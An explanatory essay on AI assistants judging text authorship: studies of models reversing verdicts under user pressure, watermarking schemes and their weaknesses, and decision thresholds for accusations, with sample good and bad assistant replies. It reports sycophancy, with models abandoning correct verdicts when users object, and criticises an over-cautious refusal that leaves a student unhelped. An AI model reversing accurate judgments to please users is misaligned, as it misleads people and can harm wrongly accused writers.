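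The last row overstates how often a single persuader succeeded, because three models took turns as persuader and a verdict counted as reversed if any of them succeeded. On their own, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reversed between 63% and 82% of other models' authorship verdicts, depending on the persuader and the scale.

Few users would object ten times. Across all the tasks, after a single expression of mild doubt, models reversed 14% of verdicts with two options and 0.5% of those on a five-point scale. After a single claim of consensus, they reversed 32% and 22%. The study doesn't report first-objection rates for authorship separately, but they were presumably higher.

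### Differences between models

The averages conceal a huge spread. These are the shares of authorship verdicts that each model reversed, averaged over the six kinds of pressure.

| Model | Two-way scale | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 52% |
| Grok 4.1 | 37% | 38% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 71% |
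| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 97% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the OpenAI and Claude models had to answer without written reasoning, while the Gemini models didn't have to. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since Grok 4.1 reversed more two-way verdicts with it than without it.

A model can also be accurate and still give way. Opus 4.6 did well in Desai and colleagues' test. It was also the most consistent of the nine models when the Meta researchers repeated a question or made trivial changes to the prompt. Anyone who checked it as Jared Mumm checked ChatGPT, by asking twice, would have found it reassuringly steady. Yet it reversed four fifths of its two-way authorship verdicts under pressure. (Firmness is no virtue in itself, of course. A program that called every text human and ignored all objections would come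 top of the table.)

### Most reversals moved away from the truth

For tasks with known answers, including authorship, the researchers checked whether each reversal moved towards or away from the truth. Between 56% and 63% of reversals moved away from it under the first five kinds of pressure, and 70% did with the adaptive persuader. Reversals were significantly more likely to be corrections in only 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and pressure, and none of the three involved authorship.

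*Jagged Judges* concludes that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment. That is a little too harsh, because a model that is usually right has more right answers than wrong ones to reverse. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 two-way verdicts right, then reverses 40, of which 24 were right and 16 were wrong. Sixty per cent of its reversals are mistakes, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. But it has reversed only 30% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so it was more likely to reverse an answer that was wrong. These figures are invented, but *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found the same tendency in eight older models under every kind of rebuttal. Even so, if a user objects to every verdict, a model that was mostly right will usually become less accurate.

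When models were pressed about authorship, 62% of reversals on the two-way scale went from "human" to "AI", while 60% of those on the five-point scale went towards "human". The direction depends partly on how many first verdicts of each kind there were to reverse, so these figures don't show a bias towards either answer.

### When several models agree

The number of models, out of nine, that agreed before anyone objected was the best of the tested predictors of whether a verdict would hold. Models reversed their verdicts less often when the initial majority was larger. The rank correlation between majority size and reversal rate averaged −0.59 across all tasks, and was −0.74 for mild doubt on the two-way authorship scale. Asking one model repeatedly, or presenting the arguments in a different order, predicted reversals less well.

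When a user objects, models are therefore less likely to reverse a verdict that several of them agree on than one on which they split. But models can also share a mistake, as all four commercial models did in Laubrock's German test.

Invented agreement was the most effective of the scripted objections. Real agreement is a useful sign, but a model that reads "three reviewers disagree with you" usually can't tell whether the agreement is real. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 63% of their right answers, compared with 16% when the peers were split. When all six were correct, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose only from 33% to 52%. Part of the difference may be because the questions a model gets wrong at first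 tend to be harder.

### Older models and a hundred texts

For most of the other tasks, the Meta researchers chose borderline cases. When they repeated one safety task with ordinary cases, the scripted objections reversed 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts. They selected the authorship texts only to balance human and machine writing, not for difficulty, so the use of borderline cases doesn't explain why authorship came out worst. But with 100 texts, a single model's reversal rate under one kind of pressure could be off by about ten points either way.

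The study also had no human comparison, and teachers might waver too if they were told ten times that three colleagues disagreed. In one safety dataset, the models reversed their verdicts about ten percentage points more often on items that had divided human annotators, so some of the reversals probably happen because the questions are hard.

All nine models are now out of date. Later studies have tested newer ones, though not on authorship, and the results vary widely. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's contrary answer on 21% of factual questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 78%. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), Opus 5 did not change its answers to moral questions at all. The paper also found that the models most easily moved by a user's stated opinion were not the ones most easily moved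 by a bare challenge. A model that keeps its verdict when a user says "I think it's AI" may therefore still change it when asked "are you sure?".

Models may give in easily on authorship because a verdict about it is so hard to check. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, pushed eight recent models towards wrong answers. The models gave in on 1.3% of plain facts, but on 48% of logic puzzles where refuting the user's answer meant combining 12 or 16 clues. On the harder puzzles, they mostly gave in where they couldn't find the answer themselves. Two of the models stopped giving in entirely on these puzzles when allowed to reason at length, because they could then solve them. More reasoning might not help in the same way with authorship, since it can't prove that a student wrote an essay.

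### One essay, two conversations

Suppose a teacher and the student she suspects each paste the same essay into the same assistant. Given the base rate and the prose, the odds are even that a machine wrote it, so the assistant should tell both of them that the text alone can't show whether one did.

Suppose a teacher and a student each ask an assistant whether the same essay was machine-written, and both object to its answer. The teacher says that the essay obviously sounds like ChatGPT, and the student says that he wrote every word. If the assistant gives way each time, it ends up telling the teacher "AI" and the student "human". Those verdicts depend only on who was asking, so they would not help a misconduct panel decide who wrote the essay.

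The teacher's impression adds almost no evidence, because it comes from the same prose the assistant has already judged. The student's denial adds a little. If 95% of students who didn't use AI would deny using it, and 80% of those who did would too, the denial lowers the probability of machine authorship from 50% to 46%. Repeating the denial adds almost nothing, because a student who has denied it once will deny it again whether or not they used AI.

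Insistence can persuade a model more often than an argument does. In Kim and Khashabi's tests, a flat statement of what the answer should be persuaded the models 85% of the time, compared with 56% for a full counterargument.

Unlike a bare objection, new evidence can justify changing the verdict. Suppose the teacher reports that two of the essay's sources don't exist. If 30% of machine-written essays and 2% of human ones have this problem, the odds that the essay is machine-written rise from even to 15:1, or 94%. But the teacher could be mistaken. The examination board in Groningen was wrong about three sources, which a judge then found. An assistant with web access should look for the sources before changing its answer.

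The student might say that his document history shows four evenings of editing. If 60% of honest students had such a history and 6% of dishonest ones could produce one, seeing it would lower the probability of machine authorship from 50% to 9%. But the assistant has only the student's claim, and if 30% of dishonest students would make the same claim, it lowers the probability only to 33%. Models may be bad at distinguishing a report of evidence from the evidence itself. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's actual output. The assistant can tell the student how much a genuine history would matter and that the teacher should see it.

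Some objections point to evidence in the text. If the teacher points out a stray sentence in which a chatbot offers to revise the essay, the assistant can look for that sentence and should change its answer if it had overlooked it. But the fact that someone can argue for a verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is right, since the Meta researchers had models write arguments for both sides of every item.

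An assistant that never changed its answer would let down a student who has a real document history. Opus 5 resisted users much better than Sonnet 5, but when a credible source made the same suggestion, Opus 5 changed its answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in small open models. On one fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist objections made without evidence cut unjustified reversals by 33 points, but it also cut justified corrections by about 50 points.

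Shapira and colleagues propose judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be true. By that standard, an assistant would be right to become more confident in the student after inspecting a convincing forged history, but wrong to clear him because he asked three times, even if he was innocent.

The teacher could also put both sides' evidence into one new conversation. Kim and Khashabi found that seven of the eight models they tested were less likely to accept a counterargument shown beside the original answer than one a user raised as an objection. GPT-4.1 abandoned 13% of its right answers in the side-by-side format and 24% in conversation. The study used older models and multiple-choice questions. The assistant also couldn't check the document history unless somebody showed it the file.

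## What developers tell users and models about judging authorship

On 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI released a free detector for machine-written text. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July because of "its low rate of accuracy".

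At those rates, the detector was about 2.9 times as likely to flag a machine-written text as a human-written one. In a class where one essay in ten was machine-written, three quarters of the flags would have been wrong, and a clean result would have lowered the probability that an essay was machine-written only from 10% to 8%. Both rates came from what OpenAI called a "challenge set" of English texts, so the detector may have done better on ordinary texts.

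OpenAI warned from the start that its detector was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, did worse in languages other than English and could be extremely confident in a wrong answer about unfamiliar text. It also said that nobody should rely mainly on the detector to make a decision. OpenAI had trained a language model on pairs of human and machine texts about the same topic. Emi and Spero later built Pangram on a similar idea and got far better results.

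### OpenAI's help pages

OpenAI still cites its own detector when it advises teachers. Its *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* answers the question of whether detectors work with "not in our experience". OpenAI says that its detector labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated, and that there were signs it could be unfair to students who had learned English as a second language. It declines to comment on other companies' detectors, but a few lines later says that such tools cannot accurately identify AI-generated content. The Chicago and Epoch AI tests of commercial detectors contradict that.

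A second page, OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, states that "ChatGPT can't reliably determine whether text was AI-generated". It adds that ChatGPT also can't reliably tell whether it wrote a text itself, and that its answers are not reliable evidence of authorship. The teachers' page calls these answers "random".

The word "random" no longer describes OpenAI's best models accurately. In Desai and colleagues' test, GPT-6.1 Sol rarely misjudged English text that was fully human or fully machine-written. The warning about ChatGPT recognising its own work still largely holds, since even the strongest model in that test could almost never name the exact model that had written a text.

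OpenAI doesn't explain why it keeps the blanket warning, but there are plausible reasons. ChatGPT has run on many models, and a help page has to be true of all of them, including those that judge authorship badly or change their answer when a user objects. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT's ability to judge authorship, some teachers would treat a chat reply as proof, and a university sued by a student could point out that OpenAI had endorsed the method.

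The warning also has drawbacks. It tells people with low-stakes questions that a fairly good source of evidence is worthless. It also appears on a help page, while the model's verdict appears in the chat, so the people most likely to misuse a confident verdict are probably the least likely to have seen the warning.

### General rules for models

Developers also write documents to shape their models' behaviour. In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes of answering a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

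Both rules are general, so applying them to authorship is an inference. If they do apply, Jared Mumm should not have been given a confident "yes" about his students' essays. But the rules don't support refusing every such question, because a hedged right answer ranks above no answer, and a model that is usually right about English essays would understate its confidence if it claimed to have no idea. The 2024 ranking doesn't establish how much evidence an accusation needs, because it treats a confident mistake about a student the same as one about a hotel review.

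### How a text watermark works

A developer can also check whether a text came from its model without judging the style, if the model adds a *watermark* to its output. This watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers can't see and that can be detected only with a secret key. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark machine-generated text so that software can identify it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Ball (2026) in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*.

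Google has used a method called SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe it as a tournament between candidate words. A simplified version with one round works like this:

1. The model draws two candidates for the next word, using its ordinary probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", it might draw "overcast" and "grey".
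2. The secret key and the last few words together assign each candidate a 0 or a 1. Without the key, these numbers look like coin tosses.
3. The candidate with the higher number wins, and a tie is settled at random.
4. To check a text later, the detector uses the key to work out the number for every word in it, then takes the average.

A person who has never seen the key picks words with a 1 about half the time. A watermarked model does so more often, because a word with a 0 can win only if the other candidate also has a 0 or is the same word. If c is the chance that both draws produce the same word, the expected average for watermarked text is

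$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1-c}{4}$$

Each candidate is equally likely to win on average across all possible keys, so the model still uses "overcast" and "grey" as often as it otherwise would.

Suppose c is one half. In 200 words, a human text should contain about 100 ones and a watermarked text about 125. A detector that allows 1% false positives has to require at least 117 ones, and it catches about 89% of watermarked texts. With 50 words, it catches about a quarter. If the model has so little choice that c is 0.9, the detector catches about 5% even with 200 words. The real system runs more rounds, which strengthens the signal, but it has the same weaknesses. When Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on computer code, where the next word is often forced, detection was close to chance.

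OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, its reasons included that the mark was easy to remove, that even a low error rate would cause many false accusations at such a scale, and that the watermark would burden non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for writing help. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain to comply with the EU law. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that the method limits how much of the model's ordinary randomness the watermark uses up. This makes the model less repetitive but the mark harder to find.

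Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own test results. With a target of 1% false positives, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. After a quarter of the words had changed, it found the watermark in only 17% of passages.

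T. J. Thomson, a media researcher at RMIT University, told Information Age that watermarks are "much more precise and reliable" for a particular model than general detectors are. OpenAI's figures don't clearly support this, since Sol, without a key, had a higher detection rate and a lower false-positive rate on English test sets than the watermark detector. However, the two were tested on different texts, and a watermark detector can use a much stricter threshold on long texts.

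A watermark's advantage is that its false positives should depend little on how a person writes. A learner's small vocabulary or a lawyer's formal prose can make a text look machine-written to Pangram or Claude, but the writer still doesn't know the watermark's secret key. A watermark can therefore add new evidence to a judgment based on style, which a second opinion on the same prose often can't do.

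### What a found watermark shows

Anthropic says in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that a watermark "cannot distinguish 'Claude wrote this' from 'Claude heavily edited this.'" A translation by Claude carries the full mark, because Claude chose every word. If a student wrote an essay in Chinese and had Claude translate it, a check would probably find the watermark even though every idea was the student's.

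Proofread text is a less clear case. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the watermark flags text Claude only proofread, which the law exempts. Anthropic replies, in effect, that this will rarely matter, because only the corrections carry the mark and there may be too few to detect. That follows from how the method works, but outsiders can't yet say how much editing would trigger a positive result. Nemecek and colleagues found in September that no company with a deployed watermark had published how it calibrated its detector.

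They also point out that nobody outside a company can check how it assigns its keys. Anthropic says that its watermark can't identify a user or a conversation. But a company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text to a customer by checking which key matched, and the text would look no different. Someone who writes anonymously with a chatbot's help has only the company's word that it isn't doing this.

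### Why a missing watermark proves little

A check with one company's key can't find another company's watermark. If Anthropic's check finds nothing, the essay could still have come from ChatGPT or from an open-weight model run without a watermark. Trying every company's detector would help, but each extra check adds another chance of wrongly flagging an honest writer.

The text may also have lost its mark or never had one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrase, translation and very short passages among the possible reasons. Some older Claude models may not mark text reliably if a developer has changed the settings that control how they pick words. OpenAI is adding the watermark to ChatGPT only in the EU for now, so its absence from an American student's essay is almost no evidence about whether ChatGPT wrote it.

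Suppose that a tenth of the essays in a European class are machine-written, that half of those come from a watermarked ChatGPT, and that half of the students who used it changed a quarter of the words. If the detector finds 95% of the unedited essays and 17% of the edited ones, it catches 28% of the machine-written essays. With a 1% false-positive rate, a negative result lowers the probability that an essay is machine-written from 10% to about 7.5%, and a positive result raises it to 76%.

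### Who can run the check

Some assistants already check images this way. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that a user can upload a file to Gemini and ask "Is this AI-generated?", and Gemini will look for a SynthID watermark. Some versions of the app also look for Content Credentials, signed records of a file's origin. Google names no other technology, so the check doesn't appear to involve an outside detector such as Pangram.

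Google and OpenAI word their negative results differently. Google tells users that if Gemini finds no watermark, the image "wasn’t created or edited by Google AI", though it could have come from another company's system. That claim is too strong, because Google admits further down the page that a watermark can become undetectable after many alterations. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that the company's public checker draws no definite conclusion when it finds nothing. OpenAI's wording is the better example to follow for text, because text loses its watermark so easily.

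None of the three companies lets the public check text:

| | Does the assistant's text carry a watermark? | Who can check text for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Yes, worldwide, for current models and many older ones | Eligible organisations and some businesses, in a private preview |
| ChatGPT | In the EU, for eligible users, introduced from October 2026 | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |
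| Gemini | Yes | No public tool |

Educational organisations are among those that can apply to Anthropic for access, so a university might get it where a teacher or an accused student would not. Anyone can use Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, but it only checks files for Content Credentials.

Even finding out whether a text should have a watermark can be hard. In a Google developer forum thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, someone apparently on Google's staff told the owner of a small games business that text from the Gemini API had no watermark, then later corrected this and said it did. Another reply confirmed that there was no public way to check.

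OpenAI is keeping its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", Rijo reports. Public access would also make it easy to edit an essay until the watermark disappeared. But restricting access leaves accused students unable to test the evidence against them. Scott Aaronson proposed an early text watermark in 2022 and helped build OpenAI's withdrawn detector. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), he said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

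Until that changes, someone who asks one of these assistants whether an essay was machine-written will generally get a judgment based on style. When asked the same question about a photograph, Gemini checks for a watermark. A user who has seen Gemini identify a fake photograph could easily assume that its answer about an essay rests on the same kind of evidence.

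## How an assistant should answer six kinds of request

An assistant that has only the text to judge from can do harm by leading someone to accuse an honest writer or by withholding evidence that would have helped. A developer who wants to limit both harms can choose from four broad policies.

### Four policies

The simplest policy is to always decline, which is roughly what OpenAI's help pages imply. The best argument for it is that it suits every model, including small ones that flag nearly a fifth of human writing as machine-written, and that no teacher can fail a student based on an assistant's verdict if the assistant never gives one. But a teacher who still suspects an essay will probably rely on her own impression or a free detector, and either may be much less accurate than a strong assistant.

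An assistant could instead always give a calibrated estimate. The person asking can then combine it with what they know about the writer, and the strongest models' judgments of English prose deserve some trust. The main objection is that a probability depends on the base rate, which the assistant doesn't know. The number may also have little basis, as Kucharski suspected of Claude's percentages.

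A third possibility is to vary the answer with the stakes, because evidence that justifies skipping a hotel review can be far too weak to justify expelling a student. However, the assistant learns the stakes only from the user, who can say "just curious" and then forward the answer to a misconduct panel. And if the estimate itself changes with the stakes, a teacher and a student can get different estimates for the same essay.

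Finally, an assistant could use a tested detector or a watermark check. A detector has a fixed threshold and often a published error rate, and its result doesn't change when a user objects. But an assistant often has no such tool for text. Google's *SynthID Detector* describes a portal that covers text and can highlight the passages most likely to carry a watermark, but the portal detects only Google's watermarks. Someone also has to explain what a score means for the decision at hand.

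These policies can be combined, because the objections apply to different parts of an answer. The assistant can give everyone the same estimate of how strong the evidence is and adjust only its advice to the stakes. It can use a tested tool where it has one, and decline only questions that can't be answered from the text. To give good advice, though, it needs a rule for how high a probability has to be before someone acts on it.

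### When a probability justifies an accusation

Let p be the probability that the writer did what the accusation says, C the cost of accusing an honest writer, and M the cost of missing a dishonest one. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because it does harm only if the writer is honest. Not accusing has an expected cost of pM. Accusing is therefore the better choice only if

$$(1-p)\,C<p\,M,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{C+M}$$

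If a false accusation is 50 times as bad as a miss, the threshold for accusing is 50/51, or about 98%. An estimate of 91% falls well short. At that probability, the expected harm from accusing is about 4.5 times the harm of a miss, and the expected harm from not accusing is about 0.9 times.

A conversation with the writer is much easier to justify. If an unnecessary conversation with an honest student is half as bad as a miss, the same formula gives a threshold of 33%. The conversation can also supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose half of the students who had a chatbot write their essay can't explain its argument, compared with one in ten honest students. If a student can't explain it, the odds of dishonesty rise fivefold, from 10:1 to 50:1, which is right at the earlier threshold. A good explanation lowers the probability of dishonesty from 91% to 85%.

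The assistant has to give the probability that the accusation is true. If there is a 91% chance that a machine worded an essay, the chance that the student cheated is lower, because the teacher may have allowed some help.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general version of this rule, using the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. With accusations the rule works the other way, and it can be right not to accuse somebody who is probably guilty. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. C should therefore measure how much worse it is to accuse an honest writer than to leave them alone, and M how much worse to miss a dishonest writer than to catch them.

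The ratio of 50 is a value judgment. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many scholars have read this as a threshold of 91%, which the estimate in the example would just about meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* notes that the threshold is 50% if both errors are equally bad, as they may be in a civil dispute. University panels in England and Wales also use this standard, which by this reasoning treats wrongly punishing a student as no worse than missing a cheat.

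The table shows how strong the evidence has to be for each ratio, starting from two base rates.

| False accusation compared with a miss | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed, 1 essay in 10 machine-written | Likelihood ratio needed, 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 9 | 99 |
| 10 times as bad | 91% | 90 | 990 |
| 50 times as bad | 98% | 450 | 4,950 |
| 100 times as bad | 99% | 900 | 9,900 |

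A detector with a ratio of 90 only just meets Blackstone's standard, and only where one essay in ten is machine-written. Pangram's own reported error rate for English academic writing gives a ratio of about 4,500, which is enough in every row at the higher base rate.

*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains that the ratio of misses to false accusations depends on the threshold for accusing, how well the judge separates guilty from innocent, and how many are guilty. A 98% threshold therefore doesn't guarantee 50 misses for every false accusation. Suppose a well-calibrated assistant gives 100 essays a 99% probability of being machine-written and another 900 a 1% probability. A teacher who accuses the writer of every essay above 98% should expect one false accusation and nine misses.

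Some philosophers doubt that a high probability of guilt is enough to convict someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and nobody knows which one did not. Any prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people would hesitate to convict him on that figure alone. A teacher who knows that nearly everyone on a course used a chatbot has the same kind of evidence against each student. One reply is that a verdict should wait until the evidence includes what a conscientious investigation would be expected to find. This fits disputes about authorship well, because a teacher can usually ask for drafts and talk to the student. Until she has done so, even a very high score is a poor reason to punish anyone.

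### How forensic scientists report evidence

A DNA analyst has a similar problem. She can compare a bloodstain with a suspect's profile, but she may know nothing about his alibi. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, which has more than 60 member laboratories, therefore asks experts to report how strong their evidence is and leave the verdict to the court. ENFSI (2015), in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science*, sets out the procedure:

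1. The expert states two competing accounts, usually the prosecution's and the defence's.
2. Before examining anything, she estimates how probable each possible finding would be under each account, so that the findings don't shape her expectations.
3. She examines the material and assigns a likelihood ratio to what she finds.
4. She reports the ratio as a number, in words from a fixed scale, or both.

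On the guideline's sample scale, a likelihood ratio of 2 to 10 is "weak support", 10 to 100 is "moderate", 100 to 1,000 is "moderately strong" and 1,000 to 10,000 is "strong". A flag from a detector with a 1% false-positive rate has a ratio of at most 100, so it is moderate support at best. ENFSI also warns that readers may take "weak support" for one account as support for the other. An assistant that calls the evidence of machine writing weak should therefore add that it still favors machine writing over human writing.

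The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) reports that the institute had applied the method to all its work since 2010.

*A Primer for Legal Practitioners* (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) contrasts two ways of reporting glass fragments on a suspect's clothes. One expert writes that the fragments are "consistent with" the broken window. Another writes that they are more likely to be there if the suspect broke the window than if he had nothing to do with it. Only the second statement compares two explanations. "This essay has features consistent with AI" has the same fault as the first statement, because it considers only one explanation.

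The strength of evidence also depends on the question it is used to answer. In Champod and colleagues' burglary example, a DNA match is more than a billion times more probable if the suspect left the bloodstain than if a stranger did. The DNA on a hammer's handle is only about 400 times more probable if the suspect handled the hammer than if someone else did and transferred the suspect's DNA to it. Likewise, evidence about who worded an essay is stronger than evidence about how the student worked.

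In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) offers experts a standard paragraph to stop readers committing the prosecutor's fallacy. On whether someone is legally guilty, it advises that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers". It also says experts shouldn't see irrelevant information such as previous convictions. If a teacher mentions that a student has cheated before, she can reasonably start from a higher probability that the text was machine-written, but the remark shouldn't change how an assistant reads the prose.

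Like the expert, an assistant has the text, while the teacher knows the assignment, the rules and the student's earlier work. But the expert's likelihood ratio should rest on relevant data or documented experience, and an assistant's is rarely measured for the kind of text it is asked about. Nobody seems to have published one for cover letters or for essays by 15-year-olds, for example. Forensic researchers estimate such ratios for writing, as in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), but verifying a person's authorship is a different task from telling a person from a machine.

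Forensic scientists disagree about what an expert should do without measurements. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues that the expert must calculate the ratio from data, and rejects personal probabilities. By that standard, most assistants should give no estimate. The Forensic Science Regulator allows an expert who has only experience to go on to give an opinion in words, as long as she says that it rests on experience and that other experts may differ.

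That is the better model for an assistant, because silence would leave the teacher with only her own untested impression. An assistant with no measured error rate for a kind of text should describe the evidence in words rather than percentages and say that it comes from style alone. Even this gives the assistant some undeserved credit, since the Regulator expects experts to check their judgment regularly, ideally on cases with known answers. A lawyer can also question an expert in court, whereas in a chat the teacher may both make the accusation and decide it, without the student present.

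The best wording is also an open question. *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), a review of research on how people understand likelihood ratios, concluded that existing studies don't settle how best to present them. Any model answer is therefore a proposal until somebody tests it on users.

### A teacher with one essay

Suppose a teacher pastes in a 700-word essay on *Macbeth* and asks whether AI wrote it. The assistant can examine the wording and the argument, and check the quotations against the play. It can't see how the student worked, what help the teacher allowed or how the student usually writes. It should therefore say how strongly the wording points to a machine and withhold any judgment about cheating. If the style does point that way, a good answer would be:

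> The wording looks more like a chatbot's than a student's. Most paragraphs end by stating a moral, and the essay makes general claims about ambition without discussing a particular scene. Some students write like this too, so the style is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote the essay. The text also can't show whether the student used help that you allow. You could ask them to explain the argument in the second paragraph and to show you any notes or earlier versions. I'd be especially careful if they are still learning English, because a judgment based on style may be less reliable for them.

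If the style points neither way, the assistant should say so and make the same suggestions. Compare a confident accusation:

> Yes, this essay was written by AI. I am 98% certain that the student did not write it.

This draws a conclusion about the student's conduct from the wording, without any evidence about the student. The percentage makes it worse because a teacher who had sensibly decided to accuse nobody below 98% would think she had met her standard, although the assistant didn't know the base rate and may not have based the number on a tested error rate.

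### An editor with a submission

An editor with a 3,000-word story has more text to judge, and a strong model can assess the prose and the ideas separately. The editor also has more options than the teacher. She can turn the story down because she doesn't like it, in which case an honest writer loses one publication, or she can accuse the writer publicly, which may end their career. Johnston reports that some writers fear losing work over a false flag before they can prove the detector wrong. The editor needs much stronger evidence to accuse the writer than to reject the story, though rejecting it over a suspicion she never tells the writer about still does some harm.

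This is a bad answer to her question:

> This story shows clear signs of AI writing. It contains 31 dashes, frequent groups of three adjectives, and an aphorism at the end of every section.

The list is persuasive because the editor can check every observation, and all of them may be accurate. But it gives only one explanation for the features. The three features also look like separate pieces of evidence, though they could all come from a taste for ornate prose.

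A better answer would compare the two explanations and suggest ways to find out more:

> The prose resembles a language model's, most clearly in the similes on the first two pages. But human writers of literary fiction also use similes like these, and I'm judging from style, without a measured error rate for the kind of fiction you publish. The plot isn't clear evidence either way. If you want to publish the story, I suggest asking the author how it developed and whether you can see a draft. You could also run the same check on stories you published before 2022 to see how often it wrongly flags your own writers.

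The old stories give the editor something like the forensic expert's data. If the check flags 5 out of 100 of them, she knows it is too unreliable to support an accusation against a contributor.

### A student who has been flagged

A student says that a detector flagged his essay and that he wrote it himself. The assistant can read the essay, but it has only the student's word about the rest. If he asks how the essay reads, he should get the same estimate as his teacher would, even if he won't like it. The assistant shouldn't certify that he is innocent, and a second opinion on the same prose would add little anyway. He needs evidence of how he wrote the essay, and he needs to know what to ask the university:

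> A chatbot's opinion is unlikely to settle this, because it would be judging the same text as the detector. A record of how you wrote the essay would help much more, so I'd save the version history and your notes now, and work on a copy if you need to change anything. You could ask which detector the university used, what the score means, and how often that detector wrongly flags writing like yours. I'd also be open about any help you had, including from a tutor or a grammar tool, and then check the rules on appeals and on bringing an adviser.

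The empty refusal is worst here:

> AI detection is unreliable, and it is impossible to know who wrote a text. Please speak to your instructor.

The first sentence is too sweeping, because the best detectors do well on ordinary English prose. The second sends the student back to his accuser with nothing to support his case. The refusal fails a student who may be innocent and has only a few days to respond, though it looks cautious because it accuses nobody.

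Old statistics can also weaken the student's defence. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) sensibly advises universities to read the evidence before trusting a score, but it begins with the 2023 test of 91 essays. If the assistant offers that test's error rate in his defence, the university can reply that the figure is out of date.

The assistant also shouldn't help him fake earlier notes or drafts. That would be dishonest, and it would make genuine drafts less valuable to every other student.

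### A reader wondering about a web review

Someone pastes in a 50-word hotel review and asks whether AI wrote it. A text that short gives the assistant little to judge, but little is at stake. If ignoring a genuine review is about as bad as trusting a worthless one, it makes sense to ignore the review when the probability that AI wrote it is above 50%. Evidence that forensic scientists would call weak may be enough, and the assistant can say which way it leans.

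It is more useful to tell the reader that authorship is probably the wrong question, because they want to know whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel and is telling the truth. A real guest may have had a chatbot tidy up a review, and someone who has never seen the hotel can write a fake one by hand.

> It's too short to say with any confidence. The generic phrasing slightly suggests a chatbot, but plenty of people write reviews like this. Real guests also use AI to tidy up their writing, so AI use wouldn't prove that the review is fake. You could check what else the account has reviewed, whether many similar reviews appeared at the same time, and whether other guests mention the same details.

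A long warning about false accusations would be out of place here. The reader isn't going to accuse anybody.

### "Did you write this?"

When a user asks "Did you write this?", "you" could mean the assistant in this conversation, the same model in another conversation, or AI in general. If the text appears earlier in the conversation as the assistant's own answer, the assistant should say yes. Otherwise it normally has no record to check, and it should say so before commenting on the style.

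A text's style is much weaker evidence of who wrote it than a record of its origin. When Desai and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol which company's model had written a text, it was right 23% of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 11% of the time. Both mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic, regardless of who had written the text. A user who asks ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay could therefore get a "yes" that mostly reflects the answer the model usually gives.

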